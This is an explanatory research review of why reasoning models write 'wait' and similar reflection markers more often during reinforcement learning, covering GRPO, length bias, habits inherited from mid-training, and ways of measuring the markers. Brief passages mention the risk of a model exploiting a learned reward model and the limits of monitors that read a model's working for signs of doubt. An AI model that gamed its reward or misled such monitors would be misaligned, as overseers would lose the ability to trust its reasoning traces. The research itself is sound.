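# Why reasoning models write "wait" more often during reinforcement learning: reward bonuses, length bias or habits from earlier training

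## What is the rise in reflection markers, and what might cause it?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. Developers commonly build such models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. As this training goes on, the working often contains more reflection markers, which are words and phrases such as "wait", "recheck" and "let me verify" that signal a check or a change of mind. The term covers only the words, since a model can write "let me verify" and verify nothing, or catch a mistake without saying so.

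The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, asked three experts for reflective words and merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words in the model's working rose five- to sevenfold over training. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each an update of the model on 32 questions. "Wait" rose more abruptly than the list as a whole. It was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Over the same run, the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

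DeepSeek also published one response from partway through training. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides, reaches a fourth-degree polynomial, and then writes: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" for both the model and its researchers, and interpreted the sudden increase in "wait" as a sign that the model's way of reasoning had distinctly changed.

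Some details of the run make the curves harder to interpret. "But", "however", "check" and "evaluate" are ordinary words in a mathematical solution, so the ten-word total includes many uses that don't signal reconsideration. The published figure is also a marker count, the total number of markers, and responses were getting longer throughout. The marker rate, the number per 1,000 tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes), could have risen much less. At step 8,200, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Length and accuracy both jumped at that point, which is about when "wait" spiked. Before the change, any response that ran past the lower limit would have been truncated and would usually have lost its reward. Stopping to start over is more likely to push a response past a tight limit than a loose one, so the higher limit may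 have contributed to the spike.

Other groups have seen similar growth. *SRPO* (2025), a report on another large reinforcement learning run, sorted its markers into groups for rechecking, hesitation and exploring alternatives. It found more reflection and backtracking as training went on, and interpreted the change as an adaptive behaviour the model acquired during optimization. "Wait" accounts for most of the markers in such counts. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched the output of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, for about seventeen reflective keywords, and "wait" made up about 97.2% of the hits.

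### The stages of training

Several of the proposed causes depend on how a model was trained before reinforcement learning. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers released the data and the intermediate versions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the training stages in order in *Olmo 3*.

The model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a body of text, here up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the web. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, more selective mixture of 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The Olmo team deliberately included reasoning traces in this mixture, which are texts that other models wrote while working towards an answer. Further training on long documents then produces the base model.

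Fine-tuning then trains the base model to imitate example responses. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the examples were about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two existing reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). A model that imitates R1's traces will pick up R1's phrasing along with its methods. The next stage trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. Reinforcement learning comes last, and it is the only stage in which the model trains on its own attempts instead of text supplied to it.

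Zero-RL skips the middle of this sequence and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no fine-tuning on reasoning traces. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and the Olmo team released zero-RL models so that researchers could study how the base model's data affects the outcome. Any new habit in a zero-RL model must come from either reinforcement learning or the base model, which makes these models useful for the present question. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, was fine-tuned on examples that DeepSeek had chosen and rewritten to sound like a person thinking aloud, including reflection and verification. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the vivid style of that model's reasoning mostly reflects this engineering. The 97.2% figure for "wait" therefore describes a model whose style DeepSeek had shaped, and it cannot be used as a measurement of R1-Zero.

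### How GRPO turns scores into updates

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from its earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO evaluates each response relative to other responses to the same question.

1. The model writes a group of responses to one question. R1-Zero wrote 16 at a time.
2. A program scores each response. With an outcome reward the score depends only on the final answer, for example 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not.
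3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides each difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
5. It applies that one advantage to every token of the response. A positive advantage makes the tokens more likely in future, a negative one makes them less likely.

For a group of G responses with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

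A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If two answers in a group of four are correct, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, their mean is 0.5, and the differences from the mean are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Dividing these by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5, gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be +1.73 and each of the others would get −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) emphasises that the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others in its group.

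The fifth step matters most for reflection markers. If a correct response has 900 tokens, each one receives +1, including every "wait", whether the check that followed caught an error or repeated a sum that was already right. A "wait" in a wrong response receives −1, even if it introduced the response's only sound step. Training can separate useful words from useless ones only over many responses.

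A little calculus shows what the averaging does. Suppose that at a certain point in its working the model writes "wait" with probability p and anything else with probability 1 − p, and that training can adjust the underlying score (the log-odds) behind p. The average push on that score is then proportional to

p(1 − p) × (R_wait − R_other)

where R_wait is the average reward of responses that continue from that point with "wait", and R_other the average for those that continue without it. The bracket sets the direction: "wait" becomes more likely where the responses that contain it end better. The factor in front sets the strength, and it shrinks towards zero as p does. A word that the model almost never writes almost never appears in a group, so there is next to nothing for the reward to strengthen. This is an idealisation. All the choices a model makes share the same parameters, so a push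 on one phrase can move another, and the formula leaves out two features of GRPO.

One is length normalization. In *DeepSeekMath* the algorithm adds up the contributions of a response's tokens and then divides the sum by the number of tokens, so each token in a long response carries less weight than a token in a short one. The other is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before the training. For each token the algorithm estimates the drift as

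x − log x − 1, where x = (reference model's probability) / (current model's probability)

which is zero when the two agree. If the reference model would write "wait" at some point with probability 0.01 and the current model does so with probability 0.10, then x is 0.1 and the drift comes to about 1.40. GRPO multiplies this by a coefficient before subtracting it. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, which makes the penalty on that token about 0.056. R1-Zero used 0.001, which makes it 0.0014, next to advantages of around 1. DeepSeek also replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so that even this weak tether moved along with the model. A tenfold increase in a word would have met very little resistance.

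Where the penalty is applied can also affect response length. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), commonly subtracts it from the reward at each token. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that the total penalty then grows with the response, which may hold length down. GRPO adds the penalty to the training loss instead. Many later projects omit it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the penalty keeps a model within the range where a learned reward model is accurate, a concern that doesn't apply when a program scores responses by comparing answers.

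### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is a reflection bonus, an extra reward that some training recipes give either for each marker or for responses whose reflection a grader approves. Markers should become more common under such a bonus whether or not accuracy improves, and should have no particular reason to do so without one. This explanation doesn't fit R1-Zero. Its reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to format, which meant enclosing the working in designated tags. DeepSeek prompted the model to reason before answering but did not mention checking. It also kept learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks because it feared the model would exploit them, so no learned grader could have favored reflective prose. A reflection bonus may well raise marker counts in other training runs, but it cannot be the general cause.

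Liu and colleagues propose that the training loss has a length bias. Length normalization penalizes a long wrong response less per token than a short wrong one, so training may drift towards longer wrong responses, which have room for more markers. If this bias causes the rise in markers, the growth should be concentrated in wrong answers, the marker count should rise more than the marker rate, and much of the effect should disappear under Dr. GRPO, their version of GRPO without length normalization or division by the standard deviation. It is unclear how far this explanation applies to R1-Zero, because the objective DeepSeek printed for that model treats each response as a whole and shows no division by length, unlike the one in *DeepSeekMath*. Liu and colleagues also found division by length in several popular open-source implementations of PPO, so the bias is not limited to GRPO.

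A third account attributes the rise to habits from earlier training. Base models are trained on a great deal of worked reasoning, some of it written by other models, and may write "wait" before reinforcement learning begins. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base does. If reinforcement learning amplifies this existing habit, "wait" should become more frequent only in models whose base already uses it, and should stay near zero in the rest however much their accuracy improves. The factor p(1 − p) gives some reason to expect this. But a habit by itself explains only why the word is available. Training could just as easily make the word rarer, so the account also needs some pressure that makes it more frequent.

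The rival explanation is that checking helps, which would create such a pressure without any bias or bonus. A model that re-examines a step will sometimes catch an error and so answer correctly more often, and an outcome reward will favour the whole response, including "wait". *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this case formally. It splits a model's behaviour into producing candidate answers and deciding whether to stop or try again, and shows that the shared advantage weights both parts equally, so a reward for the final answer also trains the decision to try again. Markers should then become more common where checks are reliable and less common where they do harm. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) provides some direct support for this in very small models. It set the error rates of the checks and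 trained the models with GRPO. The models came to reflect on 59.8% of steps when a check had a 10% chance of rejecting a correct step, but stopped reflecting entirely when the chance was 40%. However, these models had a purpose-built way of reflecting, and "wait" in an ordinary language model may not accompany a useful check.

These accounts can all be true. A base model might already write "wait" because of mid-training, reinforcement learning might make the word more common because it leads to useful checks, and a length bias might add some purposeless uses in wrong answers. The evidence needs to show how much each contributes, and in which runs.

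### Three questions under one heading

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: where the word "wait" comes from, what makes it more frequent during reinforcement learning, and whether answers would be worse without it. The R1-Zero curves provide evidence about the second question but very little about the other two. A curve that starts near zero doesn't show that reinforcement learning introduced the word, because the model may already have used it occasionally, which is a very different starting point for GRPO from never using it.

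A model that copies a reflective phrase from its training data may or may not put it to real use. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on traces with varying proportions of successful corrections. The models wrote reflective text fluently, but the chance that reflection turned a wrong answer into a right one stayed at 3–5% whatever the proportion. Zhao and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning makes the checks work. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without it. That comparison may understate the benefit of reflection, because hard problems plausibly lead to both more reflection and more mistakes.

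*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) also tests whether "wait" is useful, by preventing a trained reasoning model from writing "Wait", "Alternatively", "Hmm" and similar words. It reports more efficient reasoning with acceptable performance, so the word seems mostly unnecessary after training. However, the model may still check its work in other words, and the result doesn't show whether "wait" helped during training.

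### Why the cause matters

DeepSeek offered the surge in "wait" as evidence that reinforcement learning alone can teach a model to reflect. The surge is much weaker evidence for that claim if the base model already wrote the word, or if the responses merely grew longer. In either case, a developer who wants a model that checks its work might do better to change the mid-training data than the reward. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) ask anyone reporting an "aha moment" to state whether, and how often, the base model already used the marker.

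The cause also matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its working, since some methods of estimating uncertainty count "wait" as a sign of doubt. Kou and colleagues planted arithmetic errors in partial solutions and gave them to an Olmo 3 model before and after zero-RL. Before training, "wait" followed 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without. After training, the figures rose to 73.7% and 25.4%, so the model missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms. If one step in twenty contained an error, only about 13% of the alarms at these later rates would point to a real one. A monitor calibrated on one version of a model could therefore misjudge the next.

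## How much of the rise comes from longer answers, and how much from more frequent use?

A model can write more reflection markers by writing longer answers, or by using markers more often in answers of the same length. The two combine by multiplication:

marker count = (response length in tokens / 1,000) × marker rate

Suppose a model writes "wait" 4 times per 1,000 tokens, and training lengthens its answers from 1,000 tokens to 3,000. If the rate stays the same, each answer will contain "wait" 12 times instead of 4. The counts of other words, such as "therefore" and "equals", would triple too. A length bias with no preference for any particular word would have this effect, so it can explain a rising count but not a rising rate.

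DeepSeek's published curves for R1-Zero show only the count, but figures from Liu and colleagues allow a rough correction for length. They gave R1-Zero and its base model 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The average correct answer grew eightfold, from 621 characters before training to 4,965 after, and wrong answers grew by nearly the same factor. If the count of the ten words on DeepSeek's list had grown only in proportion to length, it would have risen about eightfold. It actually rose five- to sevenfold, so the rate for the list as a whole may not have risen at all. This comparison is loose, because the two sets of figures probably come from different questions and the averages leave out truncated responses. The rate for "wait" alone probably did rise, because the word was nearly absent at the start and an eightfold increase would still have left it rare.

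### One problem at three points in training

Kou and colleagues give an example from Olmo 3 that allows an exact calculation. They took three checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from the zero-RL run: the base model, step 700 and the final release. Before reading any answers, they decided to use the first problem that all three solved in MATH-500, a 500-question test set.

| Checkpoint | Tokens in the answer | Uses of "wait" | Uses per 1,000 tokens |
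|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2,162 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Step 700 | 2,022 | 16 | 7.9 |
| Final | 2,764 | 36 | 13.0 |

The count of "wait" grew 3.6-fold from the first measurement to the last. Longer answers contributed a factor of 1.28 and more frequent use a factor of 2.82. Between the base model and step 700, the count rose by 60% even though answers became slightly shorter.

This is only one problem, but the rate over the whole test set rose similarly, from about 5.1 to 12.7 per 1,000 tokens, a 2.5-fold increase. The rise appears whether the rate is measured per token or per sentence. At step 400 it was already 1.58 times the base model's rate per token and 1.43 times its rate per sentence. In this run, the model used the word more often for a given length of text, which a length bias alone cannot explain.

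Some of the extra uses are repetitions such as "Wait, wait", in which the second word adds to the count without adding a check. The three answers contain 0, 4 and 9 of these chains. Across the test set, the share of uses that only continue a chain rose from 11.8% to 21.3%, and leaving those out would reduce the 2.5-fold increase to about 2.2-fold. The way the word is used also changed. In the example, the base model writes "Wait, is that correct?", while the final checkpoint also uses the word to restate values that were already right, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

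Splitting a rise into length and rate does not identify its cause, because a model that writes "wait" and then redoes a step also makes its answer longer. Suppose a 1,000-token answer with 4 uses of "wait" gains four more checks of 250 tokens, each beginning with the word. It now has 8 uses in 2,000 tokens. The rate is unchanged, so the whole increase is attributed to length, even though the extra checking made the answer longer. A flat rate is what we would expect from a length bias, but extra checking can produce it too.

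### Which words to count

Both the count and the rate depend on which words are counted, and researchers have used very different lists. Liu and colleagues left out "wait" and "try again" because these often gave false positives. Language models sometimes drift off topic, where a "wait" can have nothing to do with the mathematics. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of zero-RL on ten base models, included both terms.

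| Source | Words and phrases |
|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | wait, mistake, however, but, retry, error, verify, wrong, evaluate, check |
| Liu and colleagues | recheck, rethink, reassess, reconsider, reanalyze; reevaluate and reexamine, each with or without a hyphen; reevaluation; double-check; "again" after check, think or verify; go over the steps |
| Zeng and colleagues | recheck, rethink, try again, wait, alternatively, retry, however |

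The first two lists share no entries, although several of the longer phrases contain a word from DeepSeek's list. Open-Reasoner-Zero, another open project that applied reinforcement learning to base models, used five case-sensitive patterns.

Even the strict list produces false positives. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model looks for a multiple of 23 by trying values of k in turn, and writes that if a value fails, one should "increase k and check again". The phrase is on their list, but the model is describing an ordinary search and isn't reconsidering anything.

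The choice of word list can decide what a study finds. In the outputs that *From Emergence to Control* searched, nearly every hit was "wait". The other entries on its list closely resemble those of Liu and colleagues, so a count without "wait" would have found almost nothing. Kou and colleagues found that OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which NVIDIA fine-tuned on reasoning traces, writes "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens and opens sentences with "but" 98.3 times per 1,000. It would rank among the most reflective models by DeepSeek's list, but among the least reflective if only "wait" were counted.

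Model families also use different words when they reflect. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models tend to use phrases such as "re-evaluate" and "double-check", while Llama models tend to use "think again". DeepSeek models did not use "re-evaluate" at all. A keyword list that suits one family can therefore miss reflection in another entirely.

Kou and colleagues counted DeepSeek's ten words in the output of the Olmo 3 checkpoints, this time as a rate. In the zero-RL run, the ten-word rate rose 1.9-fold, from 13.7 to 25.8 per 1,000 tokens. Without "wait", the rate for the other nine words rose only about 1.5-fold. In Olmo 3 Think, where reinforcement learning follows fine-tuning, the ten-word rate barely changed, from 11.4 to 11.6, while "wait" rose modestly from 3.9 to 4.5, so whether that model shows an increase depends on which words are counted.

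The measured increase can depend as much on which spellings are counted as on which words are. Over the zero-RL run, the share of Olmo 3's uses of "wait" written as "Wait,", with a capital and a comma, fell from 88.9% to 37.5% as forms like "Wait no" became common. Multiplying these shares by the overall rates gives about 4.4 uses of "Wait," per 1,000 tokens before training and 4.7 after. A program that searched only for "Wait," would have missed nearly all of the increase. Kou and colleagues avoided this by matching every spelling in the finished text.

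### How sampling and truncation change the rate

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the sampler favors the most likely ones. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, lowering the temperature to 0.6 raises the first to about 80%.

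The final Olmo 3 zero-RL checkpoint writes "wait" about 12.7 times per 1,000 tokens at temperature 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6, or roughly once every 13 tokens. The base model writes it about 5.1 times at either temperature. The same training therefore seems to have multiplied the rate by 2.5 or by 15, depending on the sampling temperature, so Kou and colleagues compare rates only within one series of checkpoints at fixed settings.

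Loops are a likely reason for the gap, since a low temperature makes it harder for a model to stop repeating a phrase. At a temperature of 0.6, 29.1% of the final checkpoint's responses hit the length limit, compared with 17.8% for the base model. A few loops are enough to distort a rate that pools all tokens. For example, 99 responses of 1,000 tokens with 5 uses of "wait" each contain 495 uses, or 5 per 1,000 tokens. One more response that repeats "wait," until it reaches a limit of 8,192 tokens would add 4,096 uses if every second token is "wait". The pooled rate would rise to about 43 per 1,000 tokens.

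This is one reason to count finished responses, which the model ended itself, separately from truncated ones. Another is that the limit sets the length of a truncated response, and training often changes how many responses reach it. For example, DeepScaleR is a small model trained by reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on R1's traces. Its rate of "wait" fell from 5.04 to 4.15 per 1,000 tokens over all responses, but rose from 3.65 to 4.07 among finished ones.

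Truncated responses can raise or lower the measured rate. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model to write "wait", then sampled it under several token limits. With a limit of 3,072 tokens, 46.8% of its responses were cut off, and the rate was 7.55 over all responses and 7.07 over finished ones. With 8,192 tokens, the rates were 9.13 and 6.32. When they also used YaRN, a method for extending the length of text a model can handle, the rate was lower over all responses (6.82) than over finished ones (7.52), so no fixed correction would work for all three settings.

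Counting only finished responses discards the longest attempts, which tend to come from the hardest problems. If training helps a model finish more of those, the finished responses will cover harder problems after training than before, and harder problems may call for more checking. Reporting the rate for both all responses and finished ones is safest. For Olmo 3 at step 400, the rate was 1.58 times the base model's over all responses and 1.70 times over finished ones, so truncation does not explain that rise.

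Average response length can rise without the model reasoning for longer. Zeng and colleagues tracked the share of responses that were truncated and the average length of those that stopped normally. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average length of all responses fluctuated during training mainly because the truncated share did, while responses that stopped normally stayed about the same length. In Mistral-7B, a high share of responses were truncated, and the model's responses turned out to be incoherent text in a mixture of languages.

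### Can an AI judge count reflection instead?

Word counts miss checks that a model makes without announcing them, so many researchers ask another language model to read the responses and label the behaviour. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o look for four behaviours, including verification and backtracking, during the training of DeepSeek-Math-7B, and compared its labels with counts of seven keywords. The keywords stayed rare and their frequency barely changed, while the behaviours GPT-4o identified increased markedly. In one response, the model checked a dot product and two magnitudes by recalculating them before using them to find an angle, but it used none of the seven keywords. Zeng and colleagues concluded that keywords are only weakly related to reflection.

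Labelling behaviour and counting "wait" give even more different results for Mistral-Small-24B. According to GPT-4o, verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% to about 50% of responses during reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues searched 1.5 million tokens of the trained model's output and found "wait" only seven times. The few genuine uses were all "But wait!" after the model had already given its final answer.

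Longer responses can also inflate the judged figures, which give the share of responses that contain a behaviour at least once, because a longer response has more chances to contain one. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from around 300 tokens to over 1,200. If 5% of 300-token responses contain a check, and checks are equally likely anywhere in the text, then 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of 1,200-token responses will contain one, a 3.7-fold rise with no change in how often the model checks per token. Zeng and colleagues reported that verification and enumeration (working through cases) rose three- to fourfold in this model and two others. Length could account for much of that, but hardly for a rise from almost nothing to half of all responses.

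The labels themselves may also be unreliable. The prompt included an instruction to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors", which may have encouraged GPT-4o to label generously. Zeng and colleagues reviewed by hand only behaviours that GPT-4o had already flagged, so the review could not show how many it had missed. Liu and colleagues used a smaller judge, GPT-4o-mini, which wrongly labelled a response as self-reflective because the model rejected 496 as a multiple of 3 and moved on to 492, the next step of its method. They then counted a response only when the judge and the keyword list agreed. This removes many false positives, but it also discards checks that contain none of the keywords, which a judge is supposed to find.

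Kou and colleagues checked two judges against a panel of ten annotators with PhD-level training. Without seeing the judges' answers, the panel agreed on whether each of 60 sentences revised something. The sentences came from the Olmo 3 base model and a late zero-RL checkpoint. The sample deliberately over-represented some kinds of sentence, so the percentages below are weighted to allow for that.

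| Labeller | Revisions, base model | Revisions, late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

One judge followed the human labels fairly closely, but the other showed the opposite trend. This would have been hard to predict from Cohen's kappa, the usual agreement score, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Qwen scored 0.64 and gpt-oss 0.71.

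A little algebra shows how a judge can agree reasonably well with people and still reverse the trend. If a judge catches a fraction s of real revisions and wrongly flags a fraction f of other sentences, then

judged rate = f + (s − f) × true rate

If s is larger than f and both stay fixed, errors can flatten a rise in the true rate but can't reverse it. Qwen flagged 26.0% of the base model's sentences when the true figure was 1.3%, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 25% of the other sentences. At the late checkpoint, it wrongly flagged at most about 15%. This false alarm rate fell as the trained model's writing changed, which hid the increase in real revisions.

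Over the full set of responses, the same judge had found that revisions fell from 18.0 to 13.8 per 100 sentences. Since "wait" had become more common, this seemed to suggest that the word was becoming less connected to actual changes of mind. Kou and colleagues moved this result out of their main findings after the audit. Sixty sentences are too few to measure the real trend precisely, and the 95% interval around the panel's estimate of 15.9% runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. But even the lower end of that range is above the panel's estimate for the base model, so the human labels don't support the idea that revisions became rarer as "wait" became more common.

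## Did models write these words before reinforcement learning?

Nearly all base models sometimes check their work, but only some write "wait" when they do. Researchers documented the checking first and later traced the use of "wait" through the stages of training.

### The first survey of base models

In March 2025, Liu and colleagues looked for self-reflection in six base models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek-V3-Base matters most here because DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from it. Earlier sceptics of the "aha moment" had tested only the base models behind open-source imitations of R1-Zero.

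Each model answered 500 MATH questions eight times at each of ten temperatures, or 40,000 responses per model. Liu and colleagues counted a question as showing self-reflection if the keyword list and the AI judge both found it in at least one of the eight responses. Nearly all the base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, showed some self-reflection. However, counting by question makes self-reflection look more common than it is. If each response had a 1% chance of showing it, about 8% of questions would be counted.

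A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Liu and colleagues therefore tried several prompt formats and chose the one that got each model to answer most reliably. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question with no special format. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models' pretraining data included questions joined to answers, which would make the models partly fine-tuned already. DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least inclined to answer without a format, which suggests that it is close to a pure base model, so its reflection is harder to attribute to hidden fine-tuning.

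Three published responses from DeepSeek-V3-Base contain the words "Aha", "wait" and "verify". In one, the model writes "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." while counting the entries in Pascal's triangle, then gives a correct formula for the number in the first n rows. In another, it rejects a solution that contradicts an earlier condition and proposes to verify the problem's conditions. The "Aha!" introduces a trigonometric identity and doesn't correct anything.

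None of these extracts contains a phrase from the survey's keyword list, which leaves out "wait" on purpose. The survey's counts are therefore evidence that base models check their work, while the evidence for "wait" in DeepSeek-V3-Base consists of examples. These show that the model could write the word before reinforcement learning, but not how often it did. DeepSeek's curve for "wait" starts near zero, so the rate was probably low.

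### Checking develops during pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) studied when models learn to correct mistakes. It tested 40 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, from models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Base models rarely correct themselves unprompted, so the researchers gave them mistakes to correct. For most tasks, a stronger model added small errors to a correct worked solution so that it led to a wrong answer. The researchers then added "Wait," to the end and let the checkpoint continue.

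A second version of the test used the model's own mistakes. The researchers kept only the questions that every checkpoint of a given size got wrong, gave each checkpoint its failed solution followed by "Wait,", and let it try again.

Essential AI tested the checkpoints on six sets of problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, which made 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set. The checkpoints recovered from at least one planted error in 231 combinations and from at least one of their own errors in 154. One success is a very low threshold, since the largest set of planted errors has 9,070 problems. Essential AI also counted every correct final answer as reflection, even if the response never mentioned a mistake, so some of these successes could be luck.

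Accuracy on the planted errors rose with the logarithm of the computing power used in pretraining, with an average correlation of 0.76 across the six sets. Checkpoints with more pretraining also acknowledged their own errors more often (average correlation about 0.72), but they were not much better at fixing them (about 0.36). The own-error questions were hard by design, because every checkpoint of that size had already failed them.

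The researchers supplied the "Wait," that begins the published examples, so these results don't show whether the models would have written it themselves. After only 38 billion tokens of pretraining, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model continued the supplied "Wait," with "42.6 is not a whole number." To see how much the added word mattered, the researchers repeated one of the mathematics tests without it, and again with the much stronger hint "Wait, I made a mistake". Even with no added word, models with more pretraining recovered from more errors, mostly by reaching the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

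The three conditions fit together in a simple formula:

accuracy after "Wait," = e × A_hint + (1 − e) × A_none

Here e is the share of responses that openly acknowledge an error after "Wait,". A_hint is the accuracy with the stronger hint, and A_none is the share of problems the model solves with no added word and no mention of an error. For example, if e is 40%, A_hint is 60% and A_none is 10%, accuracy after "Wait," should be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%. Adding "Wait," helps when the model then recognizes the mistake, and otherwise makes little difference.

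Olmo 2 rarely writes "wait" on its own, though it can make use of a "Wait," that someone else has written. When Kou and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter base model ordinary MATH-500 problems, it used the word only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens.

*From Emergence to Control* also found that a base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, could reflect much more often than it did by default. On MATH-500, it normally reflected in about 0.6% of cases. One example is a numbered solution whose eighth step begins "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences", wording that reasoning models seldom use. The researchers then took solutions from a version of the model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces, cut them off just before a reflection marker, and had the base model continue them. It then reflected in 18.6% of cases. The fine-tuned model reflected in nearly all of its own responses.

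The increase from 0.6% to 18.6% shows that the base model can reflect when given text that leads up to it, but not that reflection was already a suppressed habit. A base model continues text in the style it is given, and these texts were in the style of a reasoning model and stopped exactly where that model had paused to reflect. Even then, the base model reflected less than one time in five.

The researchers also compared the base model's internal activations just before it reflected with those at similar points where it did not. The two groups separated clearly in the middle layers. Some separation is expected because these activations determine what the model writes next, but the result suggests that the base model already distinguishes situations that call for a check from those that don't.

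### When "wait" entered Olmo 3

Olmo 3's released checkpoints let researchers find when in training the model began to write "wait". Kou and colleagues sampled two responses to each MATH-500 problem from the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Stage completed | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| Mid-training | 4.03 | 35.7% |
| Training on long documents (finished base model) | 4.94 | 51.2% |

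The rate was at most 0.04 at all three pretraining checkpoints, although the last came ten times as far into the run as the first. It then rose about a hundredfold during mid-training, which used less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining.

Mid-training also taught the model to solve these problems. A model that solves one problem in a thousand probably writes little that resembles a solution, so it has few occasions to write "wait". Some of the hundredfold rise could come from the model learning to respond with worked mathematics. But many models write worked mathematics without "wait", so mid-training must also have influenced the choice of words.

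These words may have come from the mid-training data. Ettinger and colleagues list nine sources of reasoning traces, which together supplied about 8.3 billion of the 100 billion tokens. The table combines three of them that have the same authors.

| Source of traces | Tokens, in millions |
|---|---|
| New traces from GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models, on mathematics, code and automatically checkable problems | 999 |
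| OpenMathReasoning traces, edited by GPT-4.1 | 850 |
| QwQ traces | 1,870 |
| General Reasoning Mix | 1,870 |
| Llama Nemotron traces | 1,250 |
| OpenThoughts2 traces | 1,250 |
| Gemini traces | 246 |

The Olmo team wanted these traces to prepare the model for both reasoning training and zero-RL. Some of the new traces target specific thinking skills, including evaluation and backtracking. To make them, the team annotated existing problems with common pitfalls and ways to verify an answer, then asked GPT-4.1 and o4-mini for traces that used those skills. Ettinger and colleagues cite research suggesting that base models with such skills may respond better to reinforcement learning.

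The mid-training mixture contained about 3.3 million documents of reasoning traces, more than the 2.3 million traces in the later fine-tuning of the reasoning version, although these counts don't measure length. Even zero-RL on Olmo 3 therefore starts from a model already trained on millions of traces.

QwQ-32B is a plausible source of the word, since it wrote "wait" 4.42 times per 1,000 tokens when Kou and colleagues tested it. If all 8.3 billion tokens of traces had that rate and the rest of the mixture never used the word, the average over the whole mixture would be about 0.37. The model's rate of 4.03 is much closer to QwQ-32B's. That makes sense if the model associates the word with traces and writes like a trace when given a mathematics problem.

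The finished base model's behaviour on other tests fits this explanation. It wrote "wait" 4.62 times per 1,000 tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but only 0.03 times on MMLU-Pro, a test of several subjects. For MMLU-Pro, Kou and colleagues used the official prompt, which shows five worked examples before the question. The questions also differ, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap. Still, researchers who used only prompts of this kind could have concluded that the base model lacked the habit.

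These results link the word to a stage of training, but not to particular documents. The traces are the most likely source, but the same mixture contained other new material, including synthetic conversations about mathematics problems, in which a speaker might well say "wait". The source of the further rise during training on long documents is also unclear, although that stage used some of the same pools of data.

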